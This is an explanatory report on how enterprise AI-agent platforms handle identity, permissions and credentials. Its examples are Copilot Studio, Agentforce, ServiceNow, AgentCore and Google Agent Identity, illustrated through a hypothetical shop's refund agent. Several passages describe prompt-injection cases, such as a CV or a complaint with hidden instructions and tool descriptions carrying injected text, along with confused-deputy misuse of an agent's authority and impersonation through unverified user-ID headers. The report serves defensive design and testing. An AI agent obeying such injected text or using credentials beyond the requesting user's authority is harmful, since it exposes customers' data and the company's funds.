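# Security models of enterprise platforms for building AI agents: permissions, tools and credentials

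## What agent platforms do and where their security is decided

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and ordinary software to carry them out. For example, an agent can issue a refund, while a chatbot can only explain the shop's refund rules. Most companies build their agents on an agent platform, which is software or a cloud service that connects a model to company systems, runs the agent and supplies the accounts it acts through.

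Much of an agent's security depends on those accounts. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026), who works at Microsoft, treats an agent as the combination of a model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available to the agent. Goel sees the main risk as authority that exceeds what the task needs, particularly when untrusted text can influence how the agent uses it. Even when every component works as designed, the agent can give a stranger something it shouldn't.

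An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can read customer records, issue refunds under $500 and send email. Each ability is useful and ordinary, but together they let the agent read private data, move money and write to anyone.

### How an agent handles a request

A tool is a function, workflow or programming interface (API) that an agent can call. Before any customer writes in, someone has to register each tool by giving the agent its name, description and input format. In a tutorial, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, registers a refund tool with a name, a one-line description and a single required input, the amount in whole dollars, with no upper limit set in the format.

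A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The platform sends the model this message, the shop's standing instructions and the list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names the refund tool and gives the amount as 40. No money has moved yet. As the AI company Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code reads the request, calls the payment system with some credential, and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either requests another tool, perhaps one that sends a confirmation email, or writes its final answer. Cohere, another model developer, documents the same cycle.

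The customer's own application usually runs the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and can complete several rounds of tool use before the application receives anything. A tester therefore has to find out whose machine runs each tool, because that determines which credentials and logs are relevant.

The cycle also explains why the shop can set the $500 limit in different places. It could write the limit into the agent's instructions, which the model will usually follow but can be persuaded to ignore. Or it could put the limit in the code between the model and the payment system, which would refuse any payment over $500 even if someone had persuaded the model to request it.

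### Four families of platform

Low-code builders are for people who don't program. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* describes a graphical tool for assembling agents from instructions, company data and connectors, which are ready-made links to other services. Its examples include a customer-service chatbot for an online shop. Microsoft manages the infrastructure and contrasts the product with Azure AI Foundry, its code-first service for professional developers. The maker, the person who builds and configures the agent, may well work in the support department.

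A second family of platforms puts agents inside business software that a company already uses. Agentforce runs on the Salesforce platform, where many companies keep their customer records, and its agents can trigger existing business processes. Salesforce's *Get to Know Agentforce Functionality* gives the example of a workflow that starts a product return. ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks and internal workflows, offers a similar product called AI Agent Studio. These agents run on systems that already hold valuable data, under a permission system that the company designed for human staff.

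Cloud platforms for developers consist of separate services. AWS's *Overview* of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lists services for running agents, managing their identities, connecting their tools, enforcing policy and recording activity. Developers can use these together or independently, so a company can run an agent on AgentCore without the policy service. Google's equivalent is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, first released on 22 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) state that it absorbed Vertex AI, the company's earlier platform for building with models.

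The last family is open-source software that an organisation hosts itself. Langflow, a visual builder under the permissive MIT licence, runs on a laptop or a company's own servers. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the user of the host machine. An organisation that hosts its own software must handle isolation, patching and the storage of secrets itself, work that a cloud vendor would otherwise share.

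These families overlap. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* lists a low-code studio alongside developer tools, and Langflow is both low-code and self-hosted. A platform's family allows a reasonable first guess about who built an agent and who runs it, but doesn't establish what the agent can do.

### Identity, permission and tokens

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. The shop authenticates a customer when she logs in with a password. When it checks whether she may see order 1182, it is making an authorisation decision.

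AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule very similar to the shop's, written in Cedar, the company's open-source policy language. It permits a refund only if the username is "John" and the amount is below 500. Cedar denies whatever no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. These checks run in ordinary code, outside the model. The plain-English requirement above the rule allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule denies a refund of exactly $500. The mismatch is harmless in a tutorial, but it is a good reason to test the rule itself and not its description. The rule also applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of $499 would all pass.

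A second version of the rule, in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, replaces John with a user called "refund-agent". This change matters more than the dollar limit. The first rule allows a refund only when the call carries John's identity, but if the agent signs in as "refund-agent", it passes the second rule's identity check no matter who is talking to it.

Programs usually call a service with an access token rather than a password. The token is a temporary credential that lets its holder use the service within set limits, and OAuth is the common standard for obtaining one. For example, a support employee signs in at her email provider and approves an agent's request to send mail. The provider then issues the agent a token for that permission alone. The agent never sees her password and can't read her inbox with the token. But an ordinary token works for anyone who gets hold of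 it, so a thief could send mail as her until it expires.

Least privilege is the principle of giving each account only the permissions its task needs. The shop's agent needs order histories and has no business with payroll. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes one way to enforce this, which the company calls role masking. The agent runs with the roles that appear both on the user's account and on the agent's permitted list:

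effective roles = user's roles ∩ permitted roles

If a manager holds the support, payroll and administrator roles, and the agent's list contains support and refunds, the agent runs with only the support role. The mask can only remove permissions, and it applies only when the agent runs under the identity of the person invoking it. An agent that runs as a fixed "AI user" keeps every role on that account.

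### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but that contains instructions meant to change what the agent does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Similarly, a customer might send the shop a complaint with a hidden request for another customer's address. David C traces the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between the shop's instructions and the customer's email. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by making the database treat user input strictly as data. He argues that prompt injection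 may never get an equivalent fix.

The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In computer security, a program is called a confused deputy when a caller with less authority gets it to misuse its own. The name goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The lecture notes *25 Confused Deputy* explain the mechanism. The compiler had permission to update a system billing file that ordinary users couldn't touch, and it let users choose a file for debugging output. When a user chose the billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

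The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler, because a stranger who can't issue refunds can write to an agent that can. Programmers could fix the compiler by making it use the right authority for each file. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no equivalent fix for it, and he advises designers to limit the agent's actions with ordinary code. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to the tools.

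He also passes on the stricter rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The shop's agent has to read strangers' complaints and then pay refunds, so the rule would take away its refund tool just when it needs it. The shop could split the work between one component that reads the complaint and another that checks the order before paying. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, review many designs of this type and find that separation makes agents somewhat less useful. If the shop keeps a single agent, it accepts a risk, though the $500 limit caps the loss on each refund.

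Vendors' material can blur the difference between instructions and enforcement. In Salesforce's Agentforce, a "topic" is a group of related actions, now called a "subagent", according to Kharrat, a product director there. Salesforce describes the written instructions in a topic as guardrails against malicious attacks, and mentions permissions on records in the next sentence. Only the permissions still work when the model follows the wrong instructions.

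### The four design questions

An agent may act with the permissions of the end user, of an agent identity (an account that belongs to the agent itself), or of an execution role (the cloud account whose permissions the running code holds). On some platforms, it can act with its maker's permissions. Goel describes a company-wide agent with broad credentials that fetches source code for employees who can't open it themselves. His remedy includes an on-behalf-of exchange, which trades the user's token for a narrower one that names both user and agent. This exchange requires more token management. Permission to talk to the agent is separate. ServiceNow controls it with access control lists, and warns that customers often mistake these lists for limits on the agent's actions.

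The security of an agent's tools depends partly on who may register a tool, whether anyone reviews it, and whether a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, can refuse individual calls. A tool's description also needs scrutiny because the model reads it. Kim and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in tool names and descriptions. Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, makes it easy to connect tools that outsiders wrote.

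Security also depends on where the platform keeps credentials. Kim and colleagues found that many frameworks guide developers to keep API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, in unencrypted environment variables. Any command the agent runs in that environment can read the keys. The alternative is a token vault, a store outside the agent's code that releases credentials under set conditions.

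The last question is what the platform logs. If an entry shows only that "refund-agent" paid out $480, the shop can't tell whether this was a proper refund or a theft. The log also needs to record the user, the conversation and the text the agent had just read. More detailed logs make attacks easier to detect, but they take up storage and fill up with customers' private messages. David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

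### Who might attack the agent

The useful way to sort attackers is by the access they start with. For the shop's agent there are four:

- An outsider whose text the agent reads. He has no account, but he can send an email or get text into a field of a customer record.
- An end user, such as a customer who talks to the agent and tries to obtain someone else's data or a refund she isn't due.
- A maker, or a colleague with edit rights, who can change the agent's instructions, add a tool or redirect its email. This person may have no access of their own to the records that the agent reads.
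- Someone who controls another agent in the same cloud account, and who may reach the first agent's data or credentials if the two share a role.

Kim and colleagues classify attackers as external, user-level or internal. They consider the internal attacker, who tampers with the model or the agent's memory, the most dangerous and the least practical. Internal access is easier to get on an enterprise platform, because a company may routinely give edit rights to hundreds of employees, and an attacker can obtain those rights with one stolen password. The survey also describes the confused deputy problem between agents, where one agent gains a privilege through another's abilities.

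Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research also defined attackers by access. For a coding assistant, they considered an outsider who could only open issues and comment, and an owner who could change the code. For an agent-building service, they considered a legitimate user. They left out the user who deploys a deliberately malicious agent, reasoning that this reveals no flaw in the platform. That exclusion makes sense for a vendor's test, but a company that lets makers build agents with more authority than they hold themselves should include that case.

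### What each kind of evidence can show

Vendor documentation describes the intended design. For example, AWS writes that its policy service intercepts every tool call before execution. This describes what the service should do when a gateway is in place, but not how many customers have set it up.

Anyone can read public source code to see what the software does. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers 70 agent projects, 67 of them open-source repositories and three known from other public material. Its method allows readers to sample large projects, as long as they record what they covered. Sampling can confirm that a check exists but can't rule one out, because it could be in an unread file.

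A penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, shows whether the safeguards held in one set-up. Eykholt and colleagues tested two commercial products in 2025, one of them using an isolated copy and its source code. Two products are too few to estimate a failure rate for the industry. Laboratory experiments do produce failure rates, but for agents and tasks that the experimenters built.

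A public disclosure of a flaw proves that a failure was possible in some version, usually one the vendor has since fixed, but not that anyone exploited it. A platform with many disclosures isn't necessarily less secure than its rivals, because researchers may have examined it more closely. Finding out how common a risky setting is requires observing deployed agents through scans, usage data or surveys, and the results cover only the organisations that the observers could reach.

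## Documented permissions: whose authority an agent uses

Suppose the online shop opens its customer-service agent to its support staff. The team lead who built the agent can read every customer record and refund up to $500. A junior employee can read only the orders in her queue, and the payment system limits her refunds to $50. She asks the agent for the history of a customer outside her queue, then asks it to refund that customer $480.

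Vendors document four options for whose permissions the agent uses. The agent can act as its maker (here, the team lead), as the end user (the junior employee), or as itself, under an account such as "refund-agent". It can also act as itself on behalf of a named user, with a token that identifies both the junior employee and the agent.

| The agent acts as | Can she read the record? | Can she get the $480 refund? | Does it work with no user signed in? |
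|---|---|---|---|
| Its maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The end user | No | No | No |
| Itself | Yes, if its account can | Yes, if its account can | Yes |
| Itself on behalf of the end user | No | No | Only with a token from an earlier sign-in |

An agent account that serves the whole team will probably have access to every queue and the full $500, so the third row often has the same outcome as the first. Each "no" is correct only if the customer database and the payment system themselves enforce the junior employee's limits. If the $50 limit exists only in the staff handbook, the agent can also pay $480 under her name.

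### Maker and end-user credentials in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, the maker chooses whether each tool uses the end user's credentials or the maker's own. Suppose a team lead builds an agent with a refund tool, and a junior employee uses it. With end-user credentials, the agent asks the employee to sign in to the payment system, or reuses her existing session, and then acts under her account. With maker-provided credentials, it acts under the team lead's account for every user. Microsoft warns that an end user could then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

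Makers have ordinary reasons to let an agent use their accounts. Microsoft suggests this for low-risk lookups such as a weather forecast, but recommends user sign-in wherever access depends on who is asking. The maker has to judge which case applies. On a Microsoft help forum, Duffy (2026) describes an agent that reads ServiceNow data. He considered his own read-only access sufficient and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. This setup lets his colleagues get answers without a separate sign-in, but it also lets them request anything in ServiceNow that Duffy can read and the tool can fetch.

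User sign-in for tools also works only in some channels. Microsoft lists Teams, SharePoint, custom websites and live chat as supported, but not mobile apps or the demo website.

An administrator can take the choice of credentials away from makers. Copilot Studio is part of Power Platform, Microsoft's family of low-code products, which divides a company's agents and apps into environments. For each environment or group of environments, the administrator can allow end-user credentials, maker-provided credentials or both. If she allows only end-user credentials, every tool of every agent there, including agents already in use, switches to them, usually within about a minute. The restriction covers connectors, built-in actions and automated workflows, and also blocks other stored credentials such as API keys.

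Agents can then no longer work alone, because every tool call needs a signed-in user. Microsoft warns that agents fail if a schedule or a background event starts them. If the shop has an agent that refunds returned goods overnight, it would stop issuing refunds on the first night after the change. The shop could keep that agent in a separate environment where maker credentials remain available, but it would still be issuing refunds with the team lead's credentials.

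Microsoft (2026) lists the restriction as in preview from September 2025 and generally available from August 2026. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by the site itelio, the August date is the 25th and the restriction is off by default. Microsoft's roadmap also includes a narrower control, planned for general availability in September 2026, that would stop makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials. Makers could presumably still run such agents themselves.

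### Which credentials are the default

Published accounts of the default contradict each other, partly because there are two settings. Microsoft's help page on the administrator's control says both kinds of credentials are enabled by default, but this describes the options a maker may choose from, not which one Copilot Studio selects when the maker adds a tool.

Microsoft's page on the security scan, an automatic check before publication, listed end-user credentials as the default for connectors and workflows in both January and May 2026. The scan warns makers who change this setting. In January, Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* also described user credentials as the default and explained how to switch to the maker's credentials.

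Reports from makers are consistent with this. In January 2026, Duffy had to find the maker option manually. The blog It Ain't Boring (2025) describes a test agent that kept prompting for a sign-in after its maker added an MCP tool, because the tool was set to use end-user credentials.

Outside researchers report the opposite. *Inside Copilot Studio*, from BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, states that the product "often selects maker-provided credentials as the default". In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says without qualification that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials. Neither account is dated or lists the tools checked.

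Microsoft wrote in a February 2026 security post that tools use end-user credentials by default, but also that makers may use their own credentials during development "because it is the default setting of certain tools". It didn't name those tools.

As of May 2026, end-user credentials were the documented default for connectors and workflows, with exceptions that Microsoft acknowledged but did not list. Maxwell-Stewart's general statement doesn't match the documentation. BeyondTrust's weaker version could well be right about some tools or an earlier release. A tester can't rely on either claim and has to check the setting on each tool, including those on agents that seem unused. According to Microsoft's February post, people can still call a published but forgotten agent, and its tools may still run with the maker's authority.

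### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft also lets an agent have its own account. Microsoft's business customers keep their accounts in a directory called Entra ID. Entra Agent ID, which adds accounts for agents, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026).

An agent identity has permissions but no password or key. As Microsoft explains, the credentials belong to a blueprint, a template from which an organisation creates one or more agent identities. The blueprint uses its credentials to obtain tokens for all of them.

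The shop might create one blueprint for three agents, one to look up orders, one to arrange returns and one to pay refunds. All three could inherit the blueprint's permission to read orders, while only the refund agent would receive permission to pay. Microsoft recommends this approach, with the minimum shared permissions set on the blueprint and the others granted to individual agents. Disabling the blueprint stops all of its agents from signing in, which Microsoft presents as a way to manage many agents at once.

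Sharing credentials also means that one breach can expose several agents. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* states that a blueprint can impersonate only its own agent identities. An intruder who gained control of the shop's blueprint could therefore act as the refund agent, even if she got in through the agent that only looks up orders. For this reason, Microsoft advises separate blueprints for agents that run on different platforms or belong to different teams.

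An agent identity can work in two ways. An autonomous agent obtains a token for itself, and administrators grant all of its permissions. An assistive agent works for a signed-in user, and Microsoft describes its token as having the user as the subject and the agent identity as the actor.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the assistive case. The junior employee signs in to the shop's application, which passes her token to the blueprint. The blueprint authenticates with its own credential and receives a second token for the refund agent. The agent then presents both tokens to Entra ID, which checks that the employee's token was meant for this blueprint and that the agent belongs to it. If both checks pass, Entra ID issues a token for the payment system. Agent identities can't show the employee a screen asking her to approve the agent's permissions, so an administrator has to approve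 them in advance for everybody.

Some services accept only user accounts. For these, an administrator can pair an agent identity with an agent's user account, which can have a mailbox and a calendar. In a preview feature documented in May 2026, Microsoft requires such an account for agents that need data from Dataverse, the database behind Power Platform, so that an administrator can assign security roles to the account.

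Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* states that Entra Agent ID leaves the underlying authentication flow unchanged for agents built in Copilot Studio. The main benefit is that administrators can see and manage the agents in one place. Microsoft says new agents have received an identity automatically since 18 March 2026, and the consultancy Simform reports that customers have been unable to opt out since July.

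Microsoft owns the blueprint for these agents, so nobody in the customer's organisation, not even an administrator, can generate a token as the agent. When a maker publishes an agent, Copilot Studio also adds permissions to the agent's identity that show which connectors it may use. The agent can use every operation in a connector unless the maker adds only single actions from it.

As of June 2026, Copilot Studio enforced these permissions at run time only for agents in Teams. In other channels, administrators could see the permissions, but Entra's sign-in rules for the agent didn't apply to its connector calls. Power Platform's separate data policies still applied to those calls. The list of permissions is also incomplete, because custom connectors, MCP servers and direct API tools don't add permissions to it.

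These permissions cover access to the connector, not to the data behind it. An agent can therefore have its own identity in Entra ID and still pay the $480 refund with the team lead's credentials. A tester who finds an agent identity still has to check whose account each tool uses.

Republishing an older agent doesn't give it an agent identity, so the company has to build a new agent and reconnect everything. Microsoft advises against doing this for heavily used agents until it offers an automatic migration.

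### AgentCore and the on-behalf-of exchange

Every agent hosted on AgentCore has its own identity, and the developer has to arrange for the agent to use the user's authority. According to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, deploying an agent on AgentCore Runtime, the hosting service, automatically creates the agent's identity, which AWS calls a workload identity. Developers who host the agent elsewhere create one manually.

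An agent that is not acting for a user can obtain a token through the call documented in AWS's *get_workload_access_token*. For outside services, AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes three options. The agent can sign in as a service account with broad access, but then its own code has to filter the data for each user. The user can approve access to each service in a browser. Or AgentCore can perform an on-behalf-of token exchange under the RFC 8693 standard, which needs no further approval from the user.

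AWS demonstrates the exchange with an assistant that the Sales and Finance departments share. Some of its data is in Salesforce.

1. An employee signs in, and the company's identity provider issues a signed token with her identity and department.
2. AgentCore Runtime checks the token's signature, expiry, issuer and department before any of the agent's code runs.
3. Runtime exchanges the token for a workload access token that ties this user to this agent and works only within AgentCore.
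4. The agent gives the workload access token to AgentCore Identity, the service that manages credentials, and asks for access to Salesforce.
5. AgentCore Identity retrieves a secret that the agent can't read and sends Salesforce the employee's identity in an exchange request.
6. Salesforce matches that identity to one of its own users and returns a token with her access.
7. The agent asks for sales opportunities without any filter, and Salesforce returns only the records that its sharing rules allow her to see.

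If the shop kept its customer records in Salesforce, an injected instruction could make the agent ask for every customer's record, but Salesforce would still return only the records in the junior employee's queue, because the agent uses her token. The agent can't ask for the team lead's token instead, because step 3 tied the request to the junior employee.

AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents* describes exchanging the user's token for one with a different audience, the field that identifies which service should accept it. The audience changes from the agent's gateway to a single outside service, while the subject, which identifies the user, stays the same. The example is a travel assistant with two client companies. If someone presents one company's token to the other's booking service, the service rejects it before any application code runs. Forwarding the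 user's original token would lose this protection, because the booking services would have to accept a token meant for the gateway.

AWS announced general availability on 30 April 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) and described the new token as "scoped-down" and carrying both identities. AWS's examples show that both properties depend on the customer's configuration.

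The travel example uses Okta, a widely used identity provider. A user, Alice, may read bookings but not change them. Okta checks these limits when a person logs in, but it treats the exchange as a request from a program, so Alice's new token lists both read and write permission. AWS works around this by adding another field with her real permissions, and the booking service has to check that field. If the shop's payment system read only the standard permission list, the exchange could give the junior employee the right to issue refunds.

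The token also may not identify a specific agent. In the travel example, the actor field identifies the client that AgentCore used for the exchange. If two agents shared this client, the field would be the same for both, and investigators would need AgentCore's own records to tell which one acted.

Another weakness is that AgentCore doesn't verify a user ID sent in a request header. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* documents this header as a second way for the calling application to tell AgentCore who the user is, intended for quick development and for companies that maintain their own user IDs. If the shop's application copied the ID from something the junior employee could edit, she could impersonate the team lead. AWS tells customers to restrict the separate permission that allows this header, take the ID from the caller's authenticated session, and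 use signed tokens in production.

Only some data sources can enforce the user's limits themselves. AWS gives the agent's execution role no access to the assistant's database. The agent has to exchange the employee's signed token for credentials that last 15 minutes and open only her department's records. This restriction holds even if someone takes control of the agent, but it separates departments, not individual employees. For document search, AWS has the agent's own code add a department filter to each query. An attacker who controls the agent could leave the filter out, so AWS suggests separate document collections for stricter isolation.

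### Agentforce and ServiceNow

Agents in business software can use the permission system that already covers the staff. According to Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*, a post on Salesforce's engineering blog, an Agentforce agent that acts for a user carries that user's identity through every later call, and an autonomous agent uses its own system identity.

Salesforce then applies its permissions at three levels. Object-level security determines which types of record, such as orders, an account can open. Row-level security determines which individual orders it can open, and field-level security determines which details appear on each one. When the agent acts for the junior employee, she might see the orders in her queue with the payment details missing, as she would when using Salesforce herself.

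An autonomous agent passes through the same three checks, but Salesforce applies them to the agent's own account, its system identity. If that account can see every order and every field, so can anyone who gets the agent to repeat what it finds. Krishnaprasad writes that an agent retrieves only what the access model permits, however it constructs the request. This is true in both cases, but it gives little protection if an administrator has given the system identity too much access. His post doesn't say which permissions a new system identity starts with, so a tester has to check them in the account.

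Salesforce's record permissions also don't cover outside systems, such as the shop's payment provider. For those, Krishnaprasad describes MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration product, which applies rules to API calls if a customer has configured them.

ServiceNow offers a similar choice between the invoking user's identity and a fixed "AI user", but with the first option, role masking limits the agent to the user's roles that are also on its permitted list. Suppose that list contains the support and refunds roles. The junior employee has only the support role, so through the agent she can look up orders but can't pay refunds. The team lead has both roles and can do both. The agent can't open any record or field that requires a role outside the list, even if the team lead can open it himself.

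An agent that runs as the AI user has no such mask. If that account has the support and refunds roles, the junior employee can use both through the agent, regardless of what her own account allows.

### A user's authority or the agent's own

Using the end user's authority lets the agent inherit limits already set for that person. An agent working for a junior employee can see and spend only what she may, and its access changes when she changes jobs or leaves. But the agent also inherits broad permissions from users who have them. If the finance director asks it to summarise a complaint that contains a prompt injection, the agent reads the complaint with the finance director's permissions. ServiceNow's mask helps by removing roles that the agent's task doesn't need.

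To act with a user's authority, an agent also needs the user to have an account in the right system. The customer with the broken kettle has a login for the shop's website but none for its payment system, so the agent can't use her authority to issue a refund. It has to use its own, and ordinary code has to confirm that the order is hers and that the refund doesn't exceed what she paid.

The on-behalf-of exchange relaxes the requirement a little. AWS notes that it works for background calls after the user has closed the browser. For the same purpose, Microsoft allows refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire. Both still require someone to have signed in earlier. The overnight returns job starts from a timer, so there may be no user token to exchange.

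For that job, an agent identity is a better choice than the team lead's credentials, but someone has to work out what access it needs. The shop could allow the account to read returned orders and refund them up to the original price, and give it no access to email or other customer records. Nothing in the platforms' documentation suggests that access is limited this way automatically, and an administrator in a hurry can easily grant the whole support role. Microsoft's design guidance is for a simple low-code agent to always act for a signed-in user or always act as itself. The shop would therefore need two agents, one that staff use under their own permissions and one that runs at night with its own narrow account.

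## Documented credential storage: where secrets are kept and who can obtain them

Even if the overnight refund agent has a narrow account in the company's directory, it can't use that account to issue refunds, because the shop's payment provider is an outside company that doesn't recognise it. The provider accepts an API key instead, and this key can refund any order. Posta (2026) calls such a key a bearer credential in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* because, like an ordinary access token, it works for anyone who holds it.

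An attacker who steals the key can issue refunds from his own computer, bypassing every limit in the agent's code, until the provider cancels the key. An attacker can also misuse the key without copying it, by hiding an instruction in a complaint that gets the agent to request a refund. The platform then supplies the key because the agent is allowed to use it. Careful storage makes theft harder but does little against misuse, so the shop also has to limit what the key can do or check each refund.

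The shop could keep the key in four places:

| Where the key is kept | Does the agent's code hold it? | Who else might obtain it? | How does the shop replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's definition | Yes, all the time | Anyone who can read the agent's code or settings | Edit and redeploy the agent |
| A managed connection or key vault | Only if the agent fetches it | Anyone the vault's administrators allow to read it | Update the connection or vault |
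| A token vault | Yes, once the vault releases it | Other agents that the access policies admit | Update the vault |
| A proxy | No | Anyone who breaks into the proxy or its store | Update the proxy's store |

In all four cases, a hidden instruction in a complaint could still trigger a refund.

### Keys in the agent's definition

The quickest way to enter a key is to paste it into the agent's instructions, code or settings. The instructions are the worst of these places because the model reads them and could repeat the key to a customer.

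Developers more often use an environment variable, a setting that the platform passes to the agent's code. The blogger heeki warns in *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity* that AgentCore's hosting service treats these variables as plain text, so developers have to encrypt the key before entering it and decrypt it in their own code. They also have to redeploy the agent whenever the key changes.

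### Managed connections and Azure Key Vault

In Microsoft's Power Platform, a connection stores the credentials that a connector uses. If the maker enters the refund key there, the connector can call the payment provider while the model receives only the result. According to rakhesh, in *Power Apps*, exporting a custom connector to another environment sensibly leaves out its OAuth secret, so someone must supply the secret again at the destination.

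Power Platform stores settings that differ between environments in environment variables, and a maker might put a secret in one as plain text. The security company Syslifters lists this as a finding in its handbook for penetration testers and points to a variable type called "Secret". A variable of this type can hold a reference to a secret that stays in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for secrets. According to Microsoft's *Use environment variables for Azure Key Vault secrets*, only custom connectors and Power Automate flows, which are automated workflows, can use these references. The organization must also give Power Platform permission to read the particular secret.

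Storing a shop's refund key in a vault protects it from someone who obtains the connector's settings. But if the shop's agent can start a refund flow that uses the key, a junior employee with no access to the vault may still get a $480 refund by asking the agent.

Agents can also fetch secrets themselves. Microsoft describes Copilot Studio agents that retrieve keys from Key Vault over a private network, which keeps the request off the public internet but still delivers the key to the agent. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault* lists a ready-made connector, available in Copilot Studio, with actions that get secrets. If a maker gave the agent one of those actions as a tool, the secret could enter the conversation like any other tool result. When an organization uses Key Vault, a tester should therefore ask whether the connector or the agent receives the secret.

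### The token vault in AgentCore

AgentCore's token vault stores API keys, OAuth tokens and the secrets used to obtain those tokens. According to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, only the combination of agent and user that originally obtained a credential can access it.

The rule is easiest to see with a token for one person's mailbox. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* follows such a token, in its case for a Google calendar:

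1. A junior employee asks the agent to send an email. AgentCore Identity checks her sign-in token and gives the agent a workload access token tied to her.
2. The vault has no mailbox token for her yet, so the agent sends her a link to the email provider's approval page.
3. She approves, and AgentCore Identity stores the provider's token under the agent's ID and her user ID.
4. The next time she asks, the vault releases the token without another approval.

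The vault won't release the junior employee's token to the team lead when he uses the same agent, or to a different agent that she uses. But heeki points out that in step 3 the application must check that the person who approves access is the person who requested it. Without this check, the junior employee could pass her link to the team lead, and the vault might store his token under her ID.

The refund key works differently, because no user obtained it by signing in. According to AWS's description of the calendar flow, which is more precise than its glossary, the vault restricts access to every credential by agent, but restricts access by user only for user-specific credentials, such as OAuth tokens. The junior employee and the team lead would therefore both use the same refund key through the agent.

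Access policies can limit which agents retrieve which credentials. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* explains how to write policies that name the permitted agents and how to attach those policies to the agents' roles. The shop could let the refund agent retrieve the payment key and refuse the agent that looks up orders. AWS's sample policies name the agents and the whole vault rather than individual credentials, although AWS says that policies can control access to those too. AWS also recommends testing the policies, which the shop could do by trying to retrieve the payment key as the order agent.

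A quota could weaken this separation. According to heeki, an account can have only 50 entries for API keys, and an agent that needs more secrets could pack several into one entry. He argues that this exposes nothing new if the agent already had access to them all. That holds for one agent, but if two agents with different needs share the entry, each gets the other's secrets.

The vault checks every request before releasing a credential, even from a caller it has already served. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* presents this as protection against "malicious or misbehaving agent code". AWS's development kit then passes the credential into the agent's code. In heeki's example, a function receives the API key as an ordinary input. This keeps the key out of the source code, but a coding mistake in that function could still write it to a log.

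The vault also can't distinguish an agent's request for the key to buy the $40 kettle from a request caused by a hidden instruction. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection.

### Who vouches for the user

The vault's rule about users works only if AgentCore identifies the user correctly. AgentCore verifies a signed token but does not verify a user ID sent in a request header. When the header is used, the calling application alone is responsible for sending the correct ID, and the vault looks up credentials for whatever ID it receives.

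The shop's application could get this wrong even if it checks every sign-in. The blog Barking Iguana describes an agent that acts on a subscriber ID because it came with a valid token, even though nothing checked that the token belonged to that subscriber. On AgentCore, a mistake like this could let the junior employee's request use the mailbox token stored for the team lead.

The header is available for agents that accept AWS's signed requests, as agents do by default. Those signatures authenticate the calling program or account, not the person it acts for. AWS recommends explicitly denying the permission to supply a user ID for any agent that doesn't need it. For agents that do need it, AWS tells customers to log which caller supplied which ID. A tester can sign in as one test user, submit another's ID and see whose credentials the agent receives.

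### Google Agent Identity

Google Cloud gives each deployed agent its own identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. To use a Google Cloud service, the agent requests an access token bound to that certificate. By default, the caller must also prove that it holds the certificate's private key, so an attacker who copies only the token can't use it from another computer.

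Google contrasts agent identities with service accounts, its older accounts for programs. Several programs can share a service account, developers can create long-lived keys for it, and another account with the right permission can impersonate it by obtaining tokens in its name. Programs don't share agent identities by default, and agent identities don't allow impersonation or long-lived keys, which a thief could find in an old code repository.

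An intruder who can run code where the agent runs is harder to stop, because he may be able to use the token and the private key together. An attacker who hides an instruction in the complaint needs neither, because the agent itself makes the call with a valid token and certificate. Google offers a separate control, the Principal Access Boundary, which limits the resources an agent can reach regardless of its other permissions. This could block the agent from payroll records, but not from the orders it needs for its work.

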